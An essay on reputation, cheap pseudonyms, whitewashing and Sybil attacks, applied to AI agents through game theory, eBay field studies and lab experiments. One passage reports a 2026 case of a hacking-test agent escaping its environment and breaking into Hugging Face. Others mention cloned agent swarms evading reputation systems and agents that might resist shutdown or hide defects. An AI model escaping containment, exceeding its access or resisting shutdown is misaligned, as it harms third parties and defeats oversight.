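# Cheap new names, shed records and copied identities: the limits of reputation for AI agents

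## How reputation holds people and programs to their promises

Reputation is what others believe about a party, whether a person, a firm or a program, because of how it behaved before. It matters most in trades where one side has to go first. Someone who pays for a parcel before it ships is relying on a stranger who could keep the money. The buyer could sue, but suing over a cheap parcel costs more than the parcel. Online marketplaces such as eBay instead publish how each seller treated earlier buyers. Bakos and Dellarocas, in *Cooperation Without Enforcement?*, compare litigation with reputation and ask whether feedback that costs very little to collect could hold people to their promises more efficiently than societies now do with the threat of litigation.

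A name's *record* is whatever others can find out about past conduct under that name. A record restrains a seller only while it stays attached to that seller, and online a seller can often drop one name and take another in minutes. This problem is older than AI, but it has become pressing again because companies now use *AI agents*, which are programs built around an AI model that carry out tasks, hire other programs and handle money with little supervision. An agent may be able to get a new name even more easily than a person can, and anyone who holds the agent's files can copy them.

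### Why cheating costs future trade

Tadelis, in *Reputation, Feedback, and Trust in Online Platforms*, explains the mechanism with a single sale. A buyer values the goods at $25 and pays $15 in advance. Shipping costs the seller $5, so a seller who ships makes $10 and a seller who keeps the money makes $15. Some sellers are honest, the rest care only about profit, and the buyer can't tell which kind she has met. If the two will trade only once, a profit-seeking seller keeps the money. The buyer gains $10 if the seller ships and loses $15 if he doesn't, so paying makes sense only if she thinks at least 60% of sellers are honest.

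Now suppose the seller can sell twice, a month apart. If he keeps the first payment without shipping, the buyer doesn't come back, and he ends with $15. If he ships, she takes him for honest and returns, so he earns $10 now and can take $15 next month by not shipping. Shipping first earns him more if a dollar next month is worth more than a third of a dollar today. In that case, even a seller with no scruples ships in the first month, then keeps the second payment because he has no later sale to lose. The buyer also needs less trust to start, because she can stop after one bad experience. If she cares about next month as much as this one, the share of honest sellers she needs falls from 60% to 3/7, about 43%.

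Reputation can hold a seller to his promises even if the same buyer never returns. As Tadelis points out, the seller only has to understand that every later buyer will see how he treated this one. Trade between strangers at medieval European fairs relied partly on this, as trade on eBay does now through its feedback pages.

An example with no last round makes the arithmetic cleaner. A seller earns 10 a round by honest work, or 50 in a single round by cheating. A payoff one round later counts 0.9 as much as a payoff now, either because the seller is impatient or because there is a one-in-ten chance that the business ends. Honesty in every round is then worth

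10 + 9 + 8.1 + … = 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100.

Cheating once earns the seller 50, after which every buyer shuns the name. That is 40 more than he would earn today by being honest, but it destroys a future worth 90. Honesty is the better choice only if he cares enough about the future. If a payoff one round later counted only 0.8 as much as one today, honesty would also be worth 50, and he would do equally well by cheating.

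All of this depends on buyers learning about past cheating. If a seller who cheats without being reported can go on trading as before, honesty in the example is more profitable than cheating only when buyers report more than four in nine instances of cheating, about 44%. Tadelis puts the share of eBay buyers who left feedback at about 65% in 2016, down from more than 80% in the site's earlier days. That would be enough if cheated buyers complained as readily as satisfied ones gave praise, but they may not. On Taobao, a Chinese marketplace, the software enters a positive rating for the seller if the seller has rated the buyer favourably and the buyer leaves no feedback.

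If the seller can take a free new name after every round, and buyers trust each new name at once, he cheats every time and collects 50 / (1 − 0.9) = 500. When a seller has to keep his name, caring more about the future gives him more reason to be honest, but with free names he faces the same choice between 50 and 10 in every round, so cheating pays five times as much as honesty however much he values the future.

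The figure of 500 is an upper limit, because buyers who keep meeting cheats under new names will stop trusting new names. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studies the convention that can follow, in which newcomers pay *dues* by accepting poor treatment before anyone trusts them.

### Predicting conduct and changing it

A record has two uses that are easily confused. *Screening* means using it to predict how a party will behave, and *sanctioning* means using the threat of a bad record to change how the party behaves. *Seller Reputation* (Bar-Isaac and Tadelis, 2008), a survey of the economic theory, distinguishes them by what the buyer cannot see. Clients may not know how able a consultant is, and her past results help them judge an ability she cannot change. They may also be unable to see how hard she works, and in that case the prospect of losing clients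 keeps her working. The survey's example of screening without sanctioning is the film *Gigli*. Reviews cannot improve a finished film, but they help people decide whether to watch it.

Most sellers combine the two, and in the parcel game screening produces the other. The buyer in the second month is only screening when she refuses to pay someone who has shown himself to be a cheat. But because the cheat expects her to refuse, he behaves in the first month, without anyone having to set out to punish him.

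That also makes the two hard to separate in data. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016), in *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard*, studied a change that reduced the strategic bias in buyers' ratings. Buyers' satisfaction with sellers rose significantly, but sellers did not leave the market in greater numbers. If better ratings had worked by weeding out bad sellers, more of them should have left. The sellers who stayed probably behaved better, which is an effect of sanctioning, though this is one change in one market. Theory can isolate sanctioning more cleanly. *Reputation Mechanism Design in Online Trading Environments with Pure Moral Hazard* assumes that everyone already knows the sellers' costs and abilities, so only their effort is in doubt. It also examines the rules for admitting new sellers as a design choice.

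The distinction between screening and sanctioning matters a great deal for software because they depend on different things staying the same. Screening works if whatever now acts under the name resembles whatever earned the record. Sanctioning works if whoever decides the conduct ends up worse off when the record goes bad. A sole trader fills both roles, but a program is separate from the people who run it, so copying the program can leave its record useful for predicting conduct but less effective at deterring misconduct.

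### New names in succession, and many names at once

A name can carry a record without revealing who holds it. Moore (2018) observes that a durable identity need not be a real name, as long as it stays stable over time within a particular context. Such a name is called a *pseudonym*, and problems arise when pseudonyms are easy to create.

*Whitewashing* means dropping a name with a bad record and returning under a new one. Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru explain in *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems* that systems that count only complaints are vulnerable to it, because a newcomer with no history looks as good as a trader with years of good service. Where praise counts too, an attacker may have to behave well for a while before he has a reputation worth abusing. The literature calls such attackers traitors.

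In a *Sybil attack*, one party runs many names that pass for independent parties. (The term comes from a book about a woman with multiple personalities.) As a whitewasher, the seller in the earlier example trades under one name at a time, cheats, discards it and opens the next. As a Sybil attacker, he runs twenty names at once, and nineteen of them buy from the twentieth and praise it. Because this creates a false good record rather than escaping a true bad one, it can be profitable even for a seller who never gives up his main name.

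Friedman, Resnick and Sami (2011), in *Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, treat whitewashing and self-promotion as separate threats, but an attacker can use both. Hoffman and colleagues note that self-promotion lets a whitewasher abuse the system for longer. In the example, the figure of 500 depends on buyers trusting a fresh name, and invented praise would help to earn that trust. *Who is the 'I' in AI? (2026)* describes a software version, in which one operator uses swarms of cloned agents, or of agents with a different model swapped in, to control markets and avoid reputation systems with plausible deniability.

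### What an AI agent consists of

It is not obvious what a record of an AI agent describes. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes the trained model, the configured agent built on it, the process running at a given moment, and the authority that a person or organisation has delegated to the agent. For reputation, it helps to split the configured agent further and to add the party behind the agent.

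| Part | What it is | Copying | Replacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that make up the trained model | Exact, for anyone who has the file | The controller can switch to another model |
| Instructions | Text that sets the agent's role, persona and limits | Trivial | A few edits; an attacker may also slip in text of his own |
| Tools | Services and programs the agent may use | A copy still needs the provider's permission | The controller or provider can add or withdraw access |
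| Memory | Stored notes from earlier work | Trivial | Anyone with access to the store can edit or wipe it |
| Credentials | Keys and tokens by which others recognise the agent | An owner can share them, a thief can steal them | The issuer can revoke or renew them |
| Controller | The person or organisation that runs the agent and takes its earnings | Impossible | Only by handing the agent over to someone else |

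One configured agent may also run as thousands of copies, called *instances*, at the same time. Otsuka and colleagues note that screening is harder because the same weights can give different outputs on the same input, and because changing an agent's configuration between enrolment and action alters its behaviour. Even an accurate record of an unmodified agent therefore shows only how it tends to behave.

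Researchers disagree about which parts should count as the agent. *Identity Is More Than Recall (2026)* defines the agent as a declared identity, an editable memory and a versioned "body" of procedures, and treats the model and the host computer as replaceable. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents (2026)* also argues that an agent's history can continue after a change of model, but only the authorised successor may resume as the sole continuation, even if another copy has identical memories and gives the same answers about who it is.

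In practice, records attach to credentials, which reveal little about the other rows of the table. ERC-8004, a 2025 proposal for public registries of agents on the Ethereum blockchain, gives each agent a lasting identifier and lets clients attach feedback to it. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, call this a protocol identity. The registry doesn't supply what they call an economic identity, a tie to someone who would bear the consequences of misconduct. Companies often don't give each agent even its own identifier. Otsuka and colleagues report that 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities, while 45.6% run them on shared keys, and a complaint about a shared key doesn't show which agent was responsible.

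### Who has to care about a lost record

Screening works even if the agent doesn't care about its record, just as reviews help people decide whether to see a film like *Gigli*. Sanctioning works only if someone wants to avoid losing the record, which could be the program or its controller.

DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, argues that the threat of a damaged reputation can't at present deter an AI program. A human operator who cuts a corner knows that doing so may damage his own future. An AI system has no career or professional standing to protect, so the consequences fall on the people and institutions around it. His example is from July 2026, when an agent that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Humans did not direct the roughly 17,600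 actions individually, but they had told the system to pursue advanced exploitation, reduced its refusals and relied on containment that failed. Engineers can retrain or shut down a model after such an episode, but the prospect of this does not deter it beforehand.

This argument has a gap, at least for reputation. A program can be deterred without suffering if it takes the loss into account. An agent instructed to maximise earnings over many rounds can compare 100 with 50 as well as any shopkeeper and ship the parcel. DeBardeleben accepts that systems can predict consequences, but replies that a system may foresee the harm and still take the shortcut if its deployment rewards finishing the task strongly enough. That seems right, but it raises the question of who set the agent's goal, and for most agents today that is the controller. A controller who loses income when the record goes bad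 has a reason to write instructions that protect the record.

DeBardeleben thinks an agent could in principle come to care about its record for its own sake. Most deployed systems lack lasting preferences about themselves, though, and a call to a language model often carries nothing over from earlier calls unless developers build in continuity. He also doubts that anyone should want such an agent, since a system with a strong interest in its own survival might resist shutdown or conceal defects. An agent that wants to avoid a bad record could also whitewash, getting rid of the record instead of behaving well.

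*Deliberative Curation (2026)*, a protocol for knowledge bases that many agents write together, uses escalating penalties meant to deter both agents that keep a memory and attentive operators. Since some agents remember nothing, it also lets agents and operators look up an agent's sanction status, and it backs the penalties with technical enforcement. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood (2025)* would spread the consequences more widely, so that agents inherit a collective reputation from their creators and organisations have a reason to shun agents that have caused harm.

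*The Agent Economy (2026)* puts the most weight on the agent's own reputation. An agent with no assets would pledge its reputation as collateral for a loan, and the penalty for default would be damage to its record. In the running example, that pledge has a deterrent value of 90 to a lender if the agent's controller has no other name to trade under, and no value if a new name is free and trusted immediately.

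## Why newcomers pay when names are free

Friedman and Resnick showed that most cooperation survives after everyone has adjusted to free names, but under an arrangement that puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage. They proved that no other arrangement does noticeably better. Their proof is for a particular game, and the result depends on most of its rules.

### A game with strangers, mistakes and free names

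Each round pairs the players at random, and each player either cooperates or defects, meaning she exploits her partner. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point, and if both defect, each gets nothing. If only one defects, she gets 2 points and her partner loses 1. Whatever her partner does, a player gets one point more by defecting than by cooperating, but defecting lowers the pair's total by one point.

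After each round, a fixed share of the players, α, leaves for reasons outside the game, and the same number of new players arrive. No player knows when she will leave. If α is 0.1, a player stays for ten rounds on average. Before any round, a player can take a new name for free, and the others then cannot tell her from a new arrival. Everyone can see the full history of every name, including whom its holder met, what both players did, and how those partners had treated others.

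If players had to keep their names, a mild rule would be enough to sustain cooperation. Everyone cooperates unless their partner broke the rule in the previous round, in which case they defect once. A player who breaks the rule gains one point now but loses two in the next round if she is still there, so she has no reason to break it as long as α, the chance that she leaves before then, is at most one half.

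When names are free, a player can break the rule, return as a newcomer and find everyone cooperating with her. A much harsher rule still works in theory: everybody cooperates until anybody defects, and from then on everybody defects forever. A new name is no escape, because the punishment falls on the whole group. But a single mistake would end all cooperation. Friedman and Resnick therefore include mistakes in their model, so that with a small probability ε a player does the opposite of what she intended. (A few malicious players who enjoy disruption have much the same effect.) Ending the punishment after a few rounds doesn't solve the problem, because in a large group somebody errs in almost every round and the punishment hardly ever stops.

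### Paying dues

The rule that survives rewards good records instead of punishing bad ones. Two newcomers cooperate with each other, and so do two established players in good standing. When an established player meets a newcomer, the newcomer cooperates and the established player defects. After one round the newcomer is established too. Everyone defects against a name whose owner has broken the rule, so the owner does best to take a new name and spend another round as a newcomer.

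Dues need not apply in every round to deter defection. A random signal that everyone sees decides which rounds they apply in. With α at 0.1, suppose an established player defects when she should cooperate. She gains 1 point, and has a 0.9 chance of still being in the game in the next round, now as a newcomer. If dues apply in that round, she has a nine in ten chance of meeting an established player, who defects and leaves her 2 points worse off. Otherwise she meets another newcomer and gets 1 point less than she could have taken under her old name. Her average loss is 1.9 points, or 1.71 after allowing for the chance that she has left. Dues deter her if they apply in at least 1/1.71 of rounds, or about 58%.

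The average payoff per round, which would be 1 if everybody always cooperated, is then

1 − α / (2 − α),

apart from small losses due to mistakes. With α at 0.1 that is about 0.95, so a player collects roughly 9.5 points over an average stay instead of 10.

Outside the game, dues take many forms. Friedman and Resnick mention that an eBay seller might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear but ship to established buyers immediately. Among people who traded *Magic* cards online, a trader with no reputation had to mail his card first and hope the other would send one back. Distrust can also do harm that the game's points don't measure. A girl deceived an online support group for parents of premature babies for months. The members then agreed to let a coordinator check that they were such parents, and the suspicion put some newcomers off.

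### Why no other rule does much better

Friedman and Resnick prove that very little of the waste from treating every newcomer badly can be avoided, even though most newcomers have done nothing wrong. They show that no equilibrium gives an average payoff noticeably above the one that dues achieve if fewer than 30% of players leave each round, mistakes are rare, and the group is large enough for many mistakes to happen in every round. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by being the only one to change.

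The proof starts from the fact that an established name must be worth more than a new one. Otherwise a player would defect, gain a point and come back as a newcomer. Because she may leave before the loss reaches her, the gap must be at least 1/(1 − α) points over a player's remaining stay, or 1.11 points if α is 0.1. The rest of the proof shows how to create that gap while destroying the fewest points. When an established player defects against a newcomer, the newcomer is 2 points worse off and the established player 1 point better off, which moves them 3 points apart and destroys only 1 point. If two newcomers defect against each other, 2 points are destroyed and each falls behind by only 1. Friedman and Resnick therefore conclude that schemes in which newcomers start with small stakes and build up trust are less efficient than schemes in which established players take something from newcomers.

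Mistakes matter because they can hide deliberate defections. Without mistakes, players could trust newcomers except in the round after a defection, and nobody would defect. With 100 players who each err 1% of the time, about 37% of rounds pass without a mistake, so a small group could still waive dues fairly often. With 1,000 players, only about one round in 23,000 is free of mistakes. Dues could instead rise or fall with the number of defections, but in a large group a single player would have almost no influence on them. Among 10,000 players with the same error rate, there are about 100 accidental defections a round, give or take 10, so one deliberate defection would go unnoticed.

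This is also why the authors hold the error rate fixed while the group grows, and only then make errors rarer. If errors became rare faster than the group grew, almost every round would be free of them and the harsh collective punishments would work again. The authors' order seems right for online trade, where thousands of people trade at once.

Turnover matters because it means some new names belong to real newcomers. If nobody ever joined, almost every new name would belong to someone who had dropped an old one, and players could punish new names freely. Turnover alone does not hide a switch, though, because in the basic game exactly as many players arrive as leave, and an extra new name would reveal that somebody had switched. Friedman and Resnick therefore let players occasionally lose their names by accident, which makes the number of new names vary.

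### What dues cost an honest seller

In the running example, a seller earns 10 a round honestly or 50 by cheating, and a payoff one round later counts 0.9 as much. Suppose buyers make every seller with a new name sell at cost for some rounds, so he earns no profit. They pay on delivery, so he never holds money he could steal.

A seller who cheats gets 50 at once. His new name then earns nothing for six rounds, after which it is established and worth 100. Because that 100 is seven rounds away, its present value is only 100 × 0.9⁷, or about 48. Cheating therefore brings him about 98 in total, less than the 100 he would get from honesty. If dues lasted five rounds, cheating would bring 103, so they must last at least six to deter it.

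A new honest seller goes through the same six rounds. His prospects are worth 100 × 0.9⁶, or about 53, compared with 100 if buyers trusted him from the start. Buyers cannot improve this much by arranging the dues differently. Cheating earns 40 more than honesty in the current round, and the punishment starts one round later, so to deter cheating, a new name must be worth at least 40/0.9, or about 44, less than an established one. The newcomer's prospects can therefore be worth at most about 56.

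A newcomer in Friedman and Resnick's game loses far less, about 5% when α is 0.1, because one defection gains a player only a tenth of what she can expect to earn over her stay. The cost is also distributed differently. When a new seller sells at cost, buyers gain what she forgoes, so dues in those rounds only move money from seller to buyers. Society loses when an honest seller stays away. If setting up shop costs 60, a seller who expects to earn 100 will open and one who expects 53 will not.

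All these figures depend on how much the seller cares about later rounds.

| Weight of a payoff one round later | Value of an established honest name | Rounds without earnings needed | Value of a new name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1,000 | 5 | 951 |
| 0.95 | 200 | 5 | 155 |
| 0.90 | 100 | 6 | 53 |
| 0.85 | 67 | 8 | 18 |
| 0.80 | 50 | No number is enough | – |

Dues burden impatient sellers far more than patient ones. At a patience of 0.8, an honest name is worth only as much as one act of cheating brings in, so the seller gains by cheating no matter how long he then has to wait. Patience here includes the chance of still being in business, so dues work worst in trades where most sellers expect to leave soon.

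### Newcomers in file-sharing networks

The file-sharing networks of the early 2000s were a natural place to study this problem, because users downloaded files from one another's computers, nobody could make them share their own, and a new name was usually free. Feldman and Chuang, in *Overcoming Free-Riding Behavior in Peer-to-Peer Systems*, cite measurements of the Gnutella network. In 2000 about 70% of its users were free-riders who offered no files, while the top 1% supplied about 37% of the shared files. By 2005 the share of free-riders had reached 85%.

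Feldman, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2004), in *Free-riding and whitewashing in peer-to-peer systems*, modelled users who differ in generosity. Each user shares files if her generosity exceeds the burden of contributing, which rises as fewer people share. The burden is 2 if half of the users share and 10 if a tenth do. Users who stop sharing therefore push others to stop, and below a certain level of average generosity the network collapses. Giving free-riders worse service can help, but they then leave and rejoin under new names, so the network has to penalise all newcomers. This reduces performance significantly only when turnover is high.

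Friedman and Resnick's formula also supports this. Dues reduce the possible payoff by about 0.5% if 1% of players leave each round, and by about 18% if 30% leave. An honest player pays dues once per arrival, so the burden depends on how many transactions follow. Real file-sharing networks may have been near the high-turnover end of this range. Feldman, Lai and colleagues (2004), in *Robust Incentive Techniques for Peer-to-Peer Networks*, note that a computer could stay connected for only minutes on average, which leaves little time to earn back any dues.

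Feldman and Chuang, in *The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms*, drop the assumption that players calculate. In their model, strategies that score above average spread through the population. They begin with tit-for-tat, which cooperates with a stranger and afterwards copies whatever the other player did last. A whitewasher always defects and then changes her name, so tit-for-tat players treat her as a stranger and cooperate with her every time. In their example she gets 5 points a round, while two tit-for-tat players get 3 each, so whitewashers spread. Cooperating with strangers less often does not stop them unless players never cooperate with strangers at all.

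Charging for names can help. If another round follows with probability 0.9, tit-for-tat holds out against whitewashers once a name costs more than about 2.2 points. Below 4 points, a defector still does best by changing her name every round, but when the price is between 2.2 and 4 she earns less that way than she would by cooperating.

The same paper also covers players who share information. One player in each pair can help the other, losing less than the other gains. Each player has a score, which is good if she helped last time and bad if she refused. Discriminators help players with good scores and help strangers with a fixed probability. Scores don't always reach the other player, so an honest player can look like a stranger too. If half of the population starts with good scores, discriminators can beat whitewashers only if they help strangers less than half the time, and even then they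 don't always win. If they never help strangers, they always win. When everyone starts with a good score, discriminators can sometimes win while helping more than half of strangers.

Even after the whitewashers have gone, the average payoff is proportional to how often discriminators help strangers. If they help 40% of strangers, the population gets 40% of what it could have had, even though every remaining stranger is honest. This loss is far larger than Friedman and Resnick's 5%, and most of the difference probably comes from what the record contains. A discriminator who refuses a stranger gets a bad score herself, so others refuse her in turn and the distrust spreads among honest players. In Friedman and Resnick's game, an established player who defects against a newcomer stays in good standing because everyone can see whom she defected against.

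Longer play helps discriminators against ordinary defectors, who collect bad scores over time, but not against whitewashers, who never do. Discriminators also lose more by helping strangers in every extra round.

### When there is no complete shared record

Friedman and Resnick assume that the public record is complete. Suppose instead that only 65% of cheated buyers in the running example complain, roughly the share of eBay buyers who left any feedback in 2016. A cheat then keeps his good name about a third of the time, and dues have to last eleven rounds to deter him. An honest newcomer's prospects fall to 31. Gaps in the record therefore hurt honest newcomers, because buyers must punish more harshly to make up for the cheats who escape.

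Feldman and colleagues simulated players who ask one another for files. Each shared file gives the receiver 7 points and takes 1 from the provider, so the best possible average is 6 a round. Some players always share, some never do, and others help a player according to how much that player has given compared with what she has taken. Players also switch to strategies that seem to do better. Even without name changes, players who relied only on their own memories averaged 3.7 in a group of 60 and 0.5 in a group of 120, because they seldom met anyone they knew. A shared record brought cooperation close to the maximum at every group size tested.

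When free-riders could change names after every transaction, helping all strangers destroyed cooperation. Refusing all strangers worked with a shared record but failed with private memories, because two willing players who refuse each other at the start never discover that the other is willing. Even with a shared record, refusal failed if nobody in the starting population shared unconditionally. Dues avoid this problem because newcomers under Friedman and Resnick's rule cooperate from the first round, and everybody can see it.

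A shared record isn't necessary, at least in theory. Deb (2008), in *Essays in Economic Theory*, studied two communities whose members meet at random, see only their own dealings and introduce themselves by names that nobody can verify. She proves that sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome that gives each of them at least what they could secure alone. To detect impostors, two players use their moves at set meetings as a kind of private signature. The moves depend on what the pair did at an earlier meeting, which nobody else saw, so an impostor may make the wrong one. The victim then punishes every member of the impostor's community, much as medieval towns held all of a debtor's neighbours liable for his debt.

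This is consistent with Friedman and Resnick's theorem. Deb's communities have a fixed membership, so a cheat can borrow a neighbour's name but cannot pass for a new arrival. She also fixes the size of the communities and then makes the players as patient as necessary, whereas Friedman and Resnick fix how long players stay and let the group grow.

### Telling newcomers from returning cheats

The theorem depends most heavily on the assumption that a returning cheat looks exactly like an honest newcomer. Feldman and colleagues tried to get around it by judging strangers as a group. Each player tracks the ratio of help strangers have recently given to help they have taken, and uses it as the probability of helping the next stranger. If strangers have given five times and taken five times, she is certain to help. If one more stranger then takes a file, the probability drops to five in six. In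 the simulations, this policy did as well as refusing all strangers when fewer than about a tenth of the players left each round, and much better than refusal when players had only private memories.

That result doesn't get around the theorem, because the two concern different questions. The simulations had 100 players by default, who learned by copying successful strategies, and the policy reacts quickly when there are many whitewashers. Friedman and Resnick ask whether one player in a very large group would gain by defecting and coming back under a new name. In a group that size, one more bad stranger hardly affects how others treat her next name. A group-wide ratio can therefore keep whitewashing from taking over even if each player is still tempted to try it.

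Recognising individual cheats would do more. If buyers in the running example recognised a quarter of returning cheats and shunned them for good, three rounds of dues would be enough instead of six, and a newcomer's prospects would rise from 53 to 73.

Buyers might also judge a stranger by what the name cost. Deb examines a market in which customers can see firms buying and selling names, and she finds that customers can keep trusting a respected name after it changes hands. In the equilibria she labels "Trust Expensive Names", competent firms set themselves apart by buying valuable names, and in those she labels "Mistrust Cheap Names", only incompetent firms use worthless ones. Dues are a sanction that customers impose on newcomers to keep everyone else honest, whereas the price of a name in Deb's market helps customers predict how able a firm is. Such beliefs can sustain themselves, because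 competent firms have a reason to avoid cheap names if customers expect only incompetent firms to use them. A competent newcomer who can't afford a better name then looks incompetent.

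## What name changes do in real markets and laboratory experiments

In Friedman and Resnick's model, established players treat newcomers so badly that nobody gains by cheating and starting again under a new name. Buyers on eBay and students in experiments also treat newcomers worse than sellers with good records, but usually not by enough to remove the temptation to do this. In experiments with free names, trade shrinks but doesn't collapse, and some sellers earn more than honest ones by cheating and switching names.

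### What an established name earns on eBay

Established eBay sellers may get higher prices for reasons other than their ratings, such as better descriptions, faster answers to questions or better goods. In *The value of reputation on eBay*, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) controlled for this by having one seller, their co-author John Swanson, sell vintage postcards under both his established name and new ones. More than 2,000 buyers had praised his established name and only one had complained. The researchers set up seven new names, and Swanson prepared 200 matched pairs of lots, such as two similar batches of Valentine cards. A random device decided which lot in each pair he sold under his established name, and the two lots went on sale two weeks apart.

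In the 198 usable pairs, 63% of the lots listed under the old name sold, compared with 56% of those listed under the new names. Resnick and colleagues estimate that buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more for lots under the old name, after allowing for lots that nobody bought at the starting price. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from just below zero to about 18%. The gap didn't shrink as the new names received their first ratings.

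A risk-neutral buyer would offer a newcomer 8% less than an established seller if she thought the newcomer was about 8 percentage points more likely to take her money and send nothing. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2003) found a gap of 7.6% in an earlier version of the study and judged it reasonable given the risk to buyers.

An 8% discount on new names is much too small to stop a determined cheat. Suppose the seller in the running example charges 50 and spends 40 on the goods, so that he earns 10 a round by trading honestly. If he instead cheats under a new name every round, he keeps the whole discounted payment of about 46 each time. At the usual weight of 0.9 on the next round, that is worth 460, compared with 100 for an established honest seller. The same discount takes 4 of the 10 an honest newcomer would have earned, a much larger share of his profit than of the cheat's.

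The same researchers also tested whether complaints hurt new names. They bought goods from three of their own new names, left one or two complaints that the goods were worse than described, and ran 35 more matched pairs comparing these names with new names that had no complaints. Buyers paid about the same to both. This was surprising because complaints do predict trouble. On one day in February 1999, eBay sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings and no neutral or negative ones received a neutral or negative rating in 0.7% of sales, compared with 2.5% for similar sellers who already had one such rating. But 198 pairs were barely enough to detect an 8% gap, so 35 pairs could easily have missed one of that size.

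### What sellers do after a bad rating

Sellers with longer histories do lose sales after a first complaint. Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, followed a panel of eBay sellers and found that weekly sales growth fell from 5% to -8% after the first negative rating. If those rates lasted ten weeks, a seller's sales would fall by 57% instead of growing by 63%.

Buyers' distrust may not explain all of that. Later negative ratings arrived 25% faster than the first and did much less damage. In an earlier version of the paper, Cabral and Hortacsu model a seller who puts in less effort after losing his clean record, which would bring in more complaints and reduce sales further. Ratings data alone can't easily separate buyers' distrust from worse work by the seller, so the postcard experiment is useful despite its small size.

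Cabral and Hortacsu also found that sellers with worse records were more likely to leave, and that sellers received complaints more often just before leaving than over their careers as a whole. Sellers who planned to drop a name and cheated on the way out would produce this pattern, but so would honest sellers who shipped late while their businesses failed. *Identity Changes and the Efficiency of Reputation Systems* (Wibral, 2014) cites a few clearer cases from Jin and Kato, who observed several eBay sellers of baseball cards build up good ratings and then fail to deliver on many auctions at once.

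This evidence doesn't show how many of the sellers who leave come back. Cabral and Hortacsu raise the possibility that sellers return under new identities, but a seller's rating history ends when he abandons his name. A platform might recognise him by his payment details, but outside researchers usually can't. There is some evidence against mass whitewashing, though. If most bad sellers had found it easy and profitable to drop their names, more names should have disappeared after the ratings change that Klein and colleagues studied.

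### Giving sellers a button to start again

Laboratory experiments can record every name change. Wibral set up two markets at the University of Bonn that differed only in whether sellers could start again under a new name. In each round, a buyer and a seller each received 10 units. The buyer could send any part of hers to the seller, the experimenter tripled the amount sent, and the seller returned as much as he liked. The buyer then rated him good, neutral or bad. Each market ran for 20 rounds, and partners changed after every round.

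In one market, sellers could wipe their ratings for free before any round, and the buyer then saw only the label "new player". Real newcomers joined in rounds 4, 8 and 13, so buyers couldn't tell from the label whether a seller was new or had wiped their ratings. A third market had no ratings. Each of the three markets had eight sessions of 12 students, for a total of 288 students.

| Average result | No ratings | Ratings, free new names | Ratings, fixed names |
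|---|---|---|---|
| Amount buyers sent, out of 10 | 5.16 | 6.00 | 7.04 |
| Amount buyers sent to "new" sellers | – | 4.88 | 7.38 |
| Buyers' return on what they sent | 16% | 36% | 61% |
| Buyer's earnings per round | 11.07 | 12.33 | 14.49 |
| Seller's earnings per round | 19.25 | 19.67 | 19.58 |

A return of 50% means the seller gave back half of the tripled sum. Free name changes therefore reduced both trust and honesty, and honesty fell more. Buyers sent nothing in 15% of rounds when name changes were free, compared with 8% when names were fixed. The evidence is somewhat weak, because with only eight sessions per market, the differences in trust and honesty just miss the usual threshold for statistical significance in the simplest tests, though Wibral's regressions are more favourable. Results also varied widely between sessions with identical rules. With free name changes, buyers' average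 return ranged from a loss of 6% in one session to a gain of 81% in another.

Sellers wiped their ratings in 28% of rounds, most often when complaints outnumbered praise by one. Buyers sent sellers with that record 3.29 on average but sent 4.88 to a "new" seller, so after the amount was tripled, a seller who wiped the record received about 15 units instead of 10. As a result, nine out of ten "new" sellers were old ones. Buyers earned a 40% return on the real newcomers but lost 10% on the returning sellers. They sent "new" sellers nearly half of what they had, though they would have done better to send nothing.

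Wibral suggests that buyers may have been lenient because they cared about behaving appropriately. I suspect the size of the stakes also mattered.

The two averages together imply that a buyer lost only about 5% of what she sent to a "new" seller, or roughly a quarter of a unit. Refusing him would have saved her that amount, but she would have shared the benefit of deterring cheats with every other buyer. In Friedman and Resnick's game, by contrast, an established player gains a point by exploiting a newcomer, so collecting these dues is in her own interest.

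Sellers earned the same on average with or without name changes, but name changes shifted earnings from honest sellers to cheats. When sellers could change names freely, those with more complaints than praise earned 20.74 a round and the others earned 18.39. When names were fixed, the two groups earned about the same.

Wibral repeated the comparison with a simpler game and 48 people in each market. A buyer kept 35 if she didn't buy, got 50 if she bought and the seller shipped, and got nothing if she bought and he didn't ship. Free name changes reduced purchases from 81% to 67% of opportunities, and shipping from 88% to 69% of purchases. Buyers bought from "new" sellers 52% of the time, down from 96%. A buyer breaks even when sellers ship 70% of the time, so at 69%, buyers in the market with free names gained nothing on average by trading.

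### Praise and complaints when names are free

Yamagishi and Matsuda (2003), in *The Role of Reputation in Open and Closed Groups*, asked whether it matters what kind of record a seller can drop. Their subjects were Japanese students who both bought and sold. A seller received 100 yen, spent between 10 and 100 of it on producing an item and kept the rest. She then set a price and advertised a quality, truthfully or not. The buyer learned how much she had spent only after paying, and the item was worth 1.5 times that amount to him.

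In the first experiment, 14 students traded in two groups. Without names or ratings, sellers spent an average of 30 yen on each item, falling to 12 yen, close to the minimum, in the last five minutes. When buyers could recognise sellers by name or see other buyers' ratings, the average was 71 yen. In the second experiment, 34 other students had both names and ratings but could take a new name for free at any time. Sellers then spent an average of 44 yen, so free name changes removed about two-thirds of the improvement.

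As in Bonn, the sellers split into types. Over 45 minutes, 38% never changed their names and 23.5% changed them more than ten times. The sellers who exaggerated quality the most changed names the most often, and those who changed names often tended to earn more.

In the third experiment, buyers could give only praise under one rule and only complaints under the other. For the first five minutes, average quality was higher under the complaints rule, at 55 against 41. Then sellers with complaints began to change names. Students changed names about ten times each under the complaints rule but fewer than twice under the praise rule, where a new name meant giving up a good score. By the last five minutes, quality under the praise rule had risen to 60, clearly higher than under the complaints rule. Sellers with higher scores also earned more under the praise rule, so newcomers, who started from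 zero, were at a disadvantage.

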